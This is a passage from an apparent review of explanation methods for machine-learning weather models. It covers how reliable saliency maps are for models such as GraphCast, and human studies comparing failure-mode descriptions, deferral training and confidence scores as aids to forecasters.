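Gradient times input can mislead in a similar way. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the plain gradient changed greatly as the researchers scrambled the network, but with gradient times input the outline of the bird in the photograph always remained visible, because multiplying by the input partly reproduces the image. Suppose a radar image has values of 60 in a storm's core, 20 in the surrounding rain and 0 in clear air, and a scrambled network has random gradients between 0.1 and 0.25. The core then scores 6 to 15, the rain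 2 to 5 and the clear air 0, so the map highlights the core whatever the random gradients are.

Recent tests on weather models are more encouraging. To check the GeoXplain software, Koprolin and colleagues scrambled all of the Aurora model's weights five times for each of three forecasts. The integrated gradients maps became almost uniform in all 15 runs. The plain gradient maps became almost uniform in 10 runs and kept little of their pattern in the other five.

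Lucatelli and colleagues tested integrated gradients and gradient times input on 50 randomly chosen forecast values and 50 with especially large errors. Both methods passed, even though gradient times input had kept the outline of the bird in the photograph. Removing the highest-scoring inputs also changed the forecasts more than removing inputs at random. Results from photographs therefore may not apply to weather models, and developers should repeat the tests on each model they intend to explain.

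A map that passes a randomisation test depends on the trained network, but it may still be inaccurate or even unrepeatable. GeoXplain also offers RISE, which hides random parts of the input and measures how the forecast changes. Two independent RISE runs on the same forecast produced maps with an average correlation of 0.06 using 32 random masks, and 0.68 using 1,024. A forecaster who saw only one of these maps could not tell that another run might highlight different places.

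### Tests with a known answer

Geoscientists have also built artificial problems in which they know the correct attributions. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2022 benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues in which the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so researchers can compare each input's true contribution with the score that an attribution method gives it. The benchmark confirmed that sensitivity and contribution are different quantities.

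Real weather variables interact, so Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 equations to calculate separate reference answers for sensitivity and for attributions with built-in and chosen baselines. They compared these with explanations of a network that reproduced 99.99% of the variation in the system. The sizes of the attribution scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the same kind of baseline, excluding one method that discards negative contributions. Correlations with the reference for the other kind of baseline were only 0.19 to 0.33. An accurate map can therefore still mislead a forecaster who misunderstands what it measures.

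The explanations also agreed least with the physics in the stable parts of the system, where the network forecast best. Small errors grow little there, so a network can learn the wrong relationships and still predict accurately, whereas in unstable regions those relationships quickly lead to bad forecasts. The weather equivalent might be a settled spell under high pressure, when a model could predict another dry day for many reasons. If the same holds for operational models, which nobody has yet tested, an odd map on a quiet day would be weak evidence of whether the forecast is right.

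Other evaluations do not need a known answer. Bommer and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods for climate science on properties such as robustness, meaning that a small change in the input should change the explanation only slightly. Higgs and colleagues point out that this criterion can penalise a correct map, because a tiny change may alter what matters most when the atmosphere is close to a tipping point. They also object to tests that remove one input at a time, because changing humidity but not temperature and wind can create an impossible atmosphere.

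### What does a map of a whole-atmosphere forecast explain?

A global model predicts the entire state of the atmosphere, not just one probability for each place as a hail model does. The smaller version of GraphCast described in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) predicts six variables at 13 heights, four variables near the surface, and rainfall, for a total of 83 maps. On its one-degree grid of about 65,000 points, each six-hour step produces around 5.4 million numbers.

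A saliency map explains only one number, which someone has to choose. In GeoXplain, the user picks a variable, a height, a time, and either a point or a box over which the software averages the forecast. A map for the wind over Brittany does not explain the rainfall there, or the position of the storm that brings both.

Averaging can also hide the information a forecaster most wants, such as where the strongest winds will be. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 m/s to one half of a box and 10 m/s to the other. The average is 20 m/s whichever half gets the stronger winds. If a small difference in the starting conditions determines which half that is, an explanation of the average might give that difference a score of zero, even though it determines which towns need a warning.

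Researchers can instead explain the forecast's error. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) does this by adding up the differences between the forecast and the weather that followed. Apart from its sign, the gradient of this error is the same as the gradient of the forecast. The gradient therefore shows where a change in the starting conditions would have altered the forecast, which is not necessarily where the starting conditions were wrong.

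Doyle and Lloveras (2026), in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, applied this approach to a five-day GraphCast forecast of Storm Pedro, which flooded parts of France in February 2026. The forecast error was sensitive to several weather systems upstream over the Atlantic and North America. A map of these sensitivities can help researchers decide where to send aircraft to collect more observations. However, the calculation requires knowing what weather occurred, so a forecaster could not have had this map when issuing the forecast.

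The smaller GraphCast has a one-degree grid, with points about 111 km apart from north to south, so it cannot represent individual thunderstorms. Its saliency maps might help with an outlook several days ahead, but not with deciding which storm to warn for.

### Are the gradients of global models physically realistic?

Saliency maps are often realistic in outline but unreliable in detail. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, compared GraphCast's gradients with the adjoint of a physics-based model. They first confirmed that they had calculated GraphCast's gradients correctly, using a test equation whose two sides agreed to 15 digits.

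They then traced a forecast at one point in the jet stream back six hours. In the physics-based model, the forecast depended on temperatures upstream. In GraphCast, it depended only on the temperature at the point itself. GraphCast's sensitivity to humidity followed an upstream pattern similar to the physics-based model's but was about ten times as strong. A map of these gradients would be faithful to GraphCast and still give a forecaster the wrong idea of how the atmosphere works. Some of the difference may arise because the physics-based adjoint leaves out processes such as convection and radiation.

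*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI model that did better. Its gradients for cyclone Xynthia resembled those from a physics-based adjoint, and they shifted west, further upstream, in longer-range forecasts. Adding the pattern of gradients to the starting conditions strengthened the cyclone's winds, and subtracting it weakened them. This suggests that the gradients were faithful as well as mostly plausible.

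However, the model was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, for which Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason. They suspect it had learned a spurious relationship. Yet its 36-hour forecast of the storm's kinetic energy had an average error of 58 m²/s², compared with 82 for ECMWF's physics-based model. Part of that gap may come from different starting data. A forecaster who distrusted the AI model because of this unexplained sensitivity would have rejected a good forecast, though developers would still have reason to check whether the sensitivity reflects a flaw that could matter in another storm.

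The broad agreement seems to extend beyond Xynthia. Doyle and Lloveras report correlations of at least 0.7 between machine-learning gradients and physics-based adjoints in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. At a correlation of 0.7, the two patterns share about half of their variation ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). This is enough to identify the weather systems that matter, but a forecaster can't tell from a single saliency map which of its finer details differ from the physics-based adjoint.

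*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) also uses gradients, in this case to trace which observations influence a forecast. GraphDOP learns directly from observations instead of from a physics-based reconstruction of past weather. Higgs and colleagues report that the results were physically coherent and that the ranking of observation types was sensible.

### Forecasters can prefer realistic-looking forecasts too

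Participants at the 2024 testbed favoured the physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS) more often than it came out ahead on objective scores, but they were judging forecasts, not explanations. From 29 April to 31 May, they compared the GFS with three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2. All four started from the same conditions. Participants rated the forecasts for day 7, focusing on an area of severe weather and using the GFS's own later analysis of the atmosphere as the truth.

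According to the summary McGovern presents, the GFS received the highest average rating. GraphCast's rating was statistically similar, while the other two were significantly lower.

The GFS's realistic detail probably appealed to participants, but detail can worsen a forecast's score. Suppose the pressure will drop by 10 units in one town and stay the same in the next. A detailed forecast that predicts the right drop in the wrong town has a squared error of 100 in each, or 200 in total. A smooth forecast of a 5-unit drop in both towns has a total of 50, and a forecast of no drop in either has a total of 100.

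The participants weren't necessarily wrong to prefer the detailed maps. A forecaster may learn more from a storm of the right strength in slightly the wrong place than from a weak, blurred one covering both towns. ECMWF also warns that models optimised too heavily for scores can produce less accurate forecasts in practice. But realistic detail doesn't guarantee sound physics. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that AI-generated hurricane winds often looked convincing but violated a basic balance of forces, especially near the storm's centre.

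Fine detail in a saliency map may even be a warning sign. In the convection experiment, the physical reference was a smooth, continuous band, and the network whose map came closest to it also made the best forecasts. The Swin Transformer's map was broken into small patches of opposite sign, which a forecaster could easily have mistaken for extra information.

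## Does telling people where a model fails work better than showing them a saliency map?

In some experiments, people made better decisions when they were told where a model fails. This was often because they followed the model more where it was reliable, and less often because they rejected its mistakes. Few of these experiments also tested attributions, so the evidence for preferring failure descriptions to saliency maps is mostly indirect. The comparison matters because forecasters ask for failure modes more than for attributions.

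### Describing the cases a model gets wrong

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw answers from a simulated AI, and 25 saw those answers plus a short description whenever a case belonged to a group that the AI handled badly. A description might give the AI's accuracy on that group as only 20%.

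Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 in one group of cases where it was weak and 1 of 5 in another. Its overall accuracy was 73% (22 of 30), although the researchers told participants it was 90%.

People with the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. But they did not do significantly better on any task than people who had the AI without the descriptions. On satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, and neither form of help made a significant difference overall.

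Cabrera and colleagues expected the descriptions to help people reject wrong advice, but they found a clear benefit of this kind in only one of the six weak groups, which contained two species of woodpecker. People working alone could tell the species apart, but those who saw the AI's answers did significantly worse, and adding the descriptions removed this drop in accuracy. A more consistent effect was that people with descriptions tended to follow the AI more on ordinary cases, perhaps because its errors now seemed confined to a few predictable groups.

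In the review task, participants with descriptions still scored below the AI's own 73%. Every review was either truthful or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answers in the two weak groups would have got seven of those ten right instead of three. If they had also followed the AI everywhere else, they would have scored 26 out of 30 (87%). Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

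The descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. A survey of those opinions would therefore have missed any effect the descriptions had on decisions.

### Some error patterns are easier to learn

Forecasters already learn many failure modes from experience. How quickly they learn them may depend on the pattern of errors, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied in *Beyond Accuracy* using a game. An AI inspected objects on an assembly line, and online workers could either accept its verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer, which earned nothing. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could only make money by learning when the AI erred.

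Workers did better when the errors followed one simple rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two. Workers did worse when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider. Even a simple rule took time to learn. One worker learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter.

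Workers had the most trouble learning when some of the AI's errors fell outside the rule. When the AI erred in 70% or 85% of the cases that fitted the rule and never in others, workers improved with practice. When it erred in 85% of the cases that fitted and 15% of the others, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%. The best strategy was the same, because accepting a verdict outside the rule still earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

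Weather guidance probably has scattered errors too. A hail model may be wrong more often in one kind of storm, but it will also make mistakes in others. This is a reason to tell forecasters about the pattern instead of leaving them to find it, although Bansal and colleagues did not test what happens when workers know the rule from the start.

Experts learn a model's weak subjects, but often late. In the trivia matches that Gor and colleagues studied, teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. They muted up to 30% more on subjects where the AIs struggled, such as music and spatial reasoning, and eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. But 73% of their muting decisions came later than the best moment, and by then the AI might already have lost them points. Giving teams a list of weak subjects before the match might have saved some of those points.

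It is less clear how much the type of error matters outside such games. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people work on diagrams with an AI that erred 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The researchers left the effect of easily learned error patterns for future work.

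### Training people with selected cases

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) provide the closest comparison between teaching people where a model fails and showing them attributions, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. They asked 150 online workers to answer questions about short passages, with the option of letting a simulated AI answer instead. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

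One group of 50 trained on nine examples that an algorithm had selected to represent different topics. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the topic. They then wrote a rule for when to use the AI. A second group trained on examples selected with LIME, an attribution method that scores how much each word influenced the AI. Both groups saw highlighted words, but only the first saw the contrasting examples and the word list.

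In the first group, 25 of the 50 people worked out the right rules, compared with 14 of the 50 in the LIME group. But the first group's answers were not clearly better than those of an untrained group. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, the first group averaged 58.2, the untrained group 57.6 and the LIME group 52.9. The untrained group had an advantage, because it could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Even people who had written accurate rules didn't always follow them.

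A later experiment found a clearer benefit. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, asked people whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. An algorithm searched earlier participants' decisions for groups of photographs where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in words, such as uncongested highways at night.

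During training, people judged a photograph from each group and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the group's description and how accurate people and the AI were on such photographs. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Some people also saw reminders during the test, and others saw the reminders without the training.

| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
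| None (people alone) | 78.5% |
| AI without lessons | 77.2% |
| AI with lessons beforehand | 82.6% |
| AI with lessons and reminders | 79.9% |
| AI with reminders only | 81.4% |

Only the group with lessons and no reminders did significantly better than the group with the AI alone. Its members also used the AI's answer more often (25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5%). But they scored higher than the AI's 79%, which greater acceptance alone can't easily explain. They had probably become better at choosing when to use the AI's answer.

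All participants, including those who had no lessons, had already seen a card listing the AI's accuracy on various kinds of photograph, such as 62% when there were one to four traffic lights. The lessons therefore seem to have added something beyond what the card provided. This suggests that forecasters could benefit from practising on archived storms before the season, as well as reading a list of the model's weaknesses. In each lesson, they could make a forecast, see the guidance and the outcome, and then read how the model usually does in that kind of weather.

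### Knowing that a model is wrong may not be enough

The same training did not improve the scores of people answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They scored 74.4% with the training and 75.0% without it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

The researchers judged each possible failure pattern by two measures. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within the pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers within it divided by the number of right ones. GPT-3.5 did have patterns worth teaching, so a lack of them could not explain the result. However, automated methods had mixed success in finding the known patterns, and the method from the 2023 experiment did not find them accurately.

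Stringham and colleagues also found that people who learned the patterns got better at predicting when the model would be wrong, but did not answer the questions more accurately. Someone may know that the AI is bad at algebra and still be unable to solve the equation. In the car-price experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that people who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Forecasters have other evidence, so they may gain more from a warning, but only in weather where their own judgement is better than the model's.

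Coverage and error ratio can also be used to compare failure modes with saliency maps. In the earlier example, the hail guidance is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the maps look odd on 8 of the wrong forecasts and 12 of the right ones. Suppose developers also know that the model performs poorly on shallow storms, which account for 6 of the wrong forecasts and 4 of the right ones.

| Warning sign | Coverage | Error ratio | Effect of reversing every such forecast |
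|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-looking map | 8/20 = 40% | 8/12 = 0.67 | 4 fewer correct |
| Shallow storm | 6/20 = 30% | 6/4 = 1.5 | 2 more correct |

Reversing yes-or-no forecasts helps only when the error ratio is above 1. Developers could measure the real figures for both signs on the same archive before asking any forecaster to use them.

More accurate models may have fewer failure patterns to teach people. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. If weather models improve in the same way, a short list of failure modes will cover a smaller share of their remaining errors.

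### Showing how confident the model is

A model can also show how likely each answer is to be right. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this with 72 online workers who predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right 75% of the time and the workers alone 65%. Half the workers saw a confidence score, stated as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people.

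Workers who saw the AI's confidence score used its prediction more often when the score was above 80%, while workers who didn't see the score used the prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Seeing the score did not make workers more accurate. The cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for people, and workers alone were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, so doubting the AI did not lead them to better answers.

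In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed nine people a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. They found no evidence that the chart worked as a warning, although a chart in which no feature stands out might make people doubt the prediction. People used the AI about equally often whether it was confident or not, and the explanations did not improve accuracy. With only nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

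Explanations can also make people more confident in themselves without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose during the experiment. Knowing that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past did not lead them to use it well either.

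A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated. If a hail model gives a 70% probability for each of 100 storms, about 70 of them should produce hail. If only 40 do, people who rely on the score will follow the model too readily when they should be cautious. A model can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in particular kinds of weather.

| Type of storm | Storms | Probability shown | Storms with hail |
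|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 60 | 70% | 54 (90%) |
| Part of a line | 40 | 70% | 16 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 70% | 70 (70%) |

The model looks perfectly calibrated in the bottom row, but its probability is too low for isolated storms and much too high for storms in a line. A forecaster who knew this could use 90% for isolated storms and 40% for storms in a line, which would improve the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15. A description of skill by weather type can therefore add useful information to a calibrated probability. A saliency map for a storm in a line might show that the model had responded to the storm's core, but not that hail falls from only 40% of such storms.

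### What researchers have tested for weather guidance

Showing forecasters similar past cases could give them a more concrete idea of when a model fails. The Korean example-based tool already retrieves such cases. To build it, Kim and colleagues split each radar image into areas of rain and recorded the network's internal activity for each area. They then trained a simple classifier for each rainfall mechanism, such as a front or air rising over mountains, to recognise the activity that tends to accompany it.

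For each search, the classifiers pick the three most likely mechanisms, and the tool compares only the parts of the network that are most informative about those mechanisms. In tests, an average of 47% of the top three retrieved cases matched on the labels.

The tool shows which cases the model treats as similar, but not when the model fails. Developers could add how well the model's forecast verified in each retrieved case, but three cases would be too few to judge by. A model that is right only half the time in that kind of weather would be right in all three cases one time in eight. A success rate over the 50 most similar cases would be more informative, if the archive contained enough good matches.

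Researchers have evaluated these kinds of information for weather forecasters in very different ways:

| Information | Evaluation | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Skill by rainfall type and corrected confidence | Korean interface study | Opinions of four forecasters, plus calibration on model data |
| Similar cases and rainfall mechanisms | Korean example-based tool | Searches and labels on model data, plus user interviews about the design |
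| Tornado probabilities, tried on live and archived storms | TORP testbed | Opinions of 18 forecasters and accounts of individual cases |
| Hazard probabilities with explanation graphics | Warn-on-Forecast trial | Accuracy of forecasters' outlooks |

Only the trial in the last row measured decisions against a control group, and it tested the probabilities and the graphics together. The evidence that failure descriptions improve decisions therefore comes from studies of people judging birds and traffic lights.

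### Failures that nobody has listed

A list of failure modes can include only what developers have already found, and they have few cases of rare weather to search. With so few cases, they can also mistake chance errors for a failure mode. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time in every kind of weather, and developers check ten cases of each of 20 weather types. There is about an even chance that at least one type will show five or more errors. Developers should confirm each apparent failure mode on a separate set of cases before they warn forecasters about it.

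Retraining a model can make a correct list of its failures wrong. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier work in which an update made an AI more accurate but its users less accurate, because the update introduced errors where they had learned to trust the AI. Suppose a hail model is wrong in 15 of 20 shallow storms and 5 of 80 others. A forecaster who is right in 70% of shallow storms uses their own judgement for those and follows the model for the rest, getting 14 + 75 = 89 of the 100 right.

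Retraining has raised the model's accuracy from 80% to 85%. It is now wrong in only 3 of the 20 shallow storms but in 12 of the 80 others. If the forecaster keeps the old habit, they now get 14 + 68 = 82 right, fewer than before and fewer than the model alone. An updated list would help, but to write one, developers would need to verify the new model over enough storms.

Supporters of saliency maps can reply that a map doesn't depend on a list of known failures. Because one comes with every forecast, it might reveal a new failure the first day it occurs, such as the model responding to a streak caused by a faulty radar.

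There is some evidence that explanations can expose unexpected flaws in a model. Zhang and colleagues mention a study in which explanations revealed that an image classifier relied on snow in photographs of huskies. That discovery helped people debug the model, but debugging is a different task from deciding within five minutes whether to follow one forecast. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model with no obvious flaw in its overall logic can still be wrong in a particular case.

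Other evidence counts against the reply. Attributions failed to reveal unfamiliar artefacts in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. Heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased models in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. A saliency map may therefore also require users to know the failure mode in advance, because they have to recognise what the bright patch means.

Researchers could test this by training forecasters on all but one of a model's known failure modes. The forecasters would then review the same archived forecasts, including some with the omitted failure, but only some forecasters would see saliency maps. If those with maps rejected more of the unfamiliar errors without rejecting more correct forecasts, the maps would have helped them catch a failure that their training had not covered.
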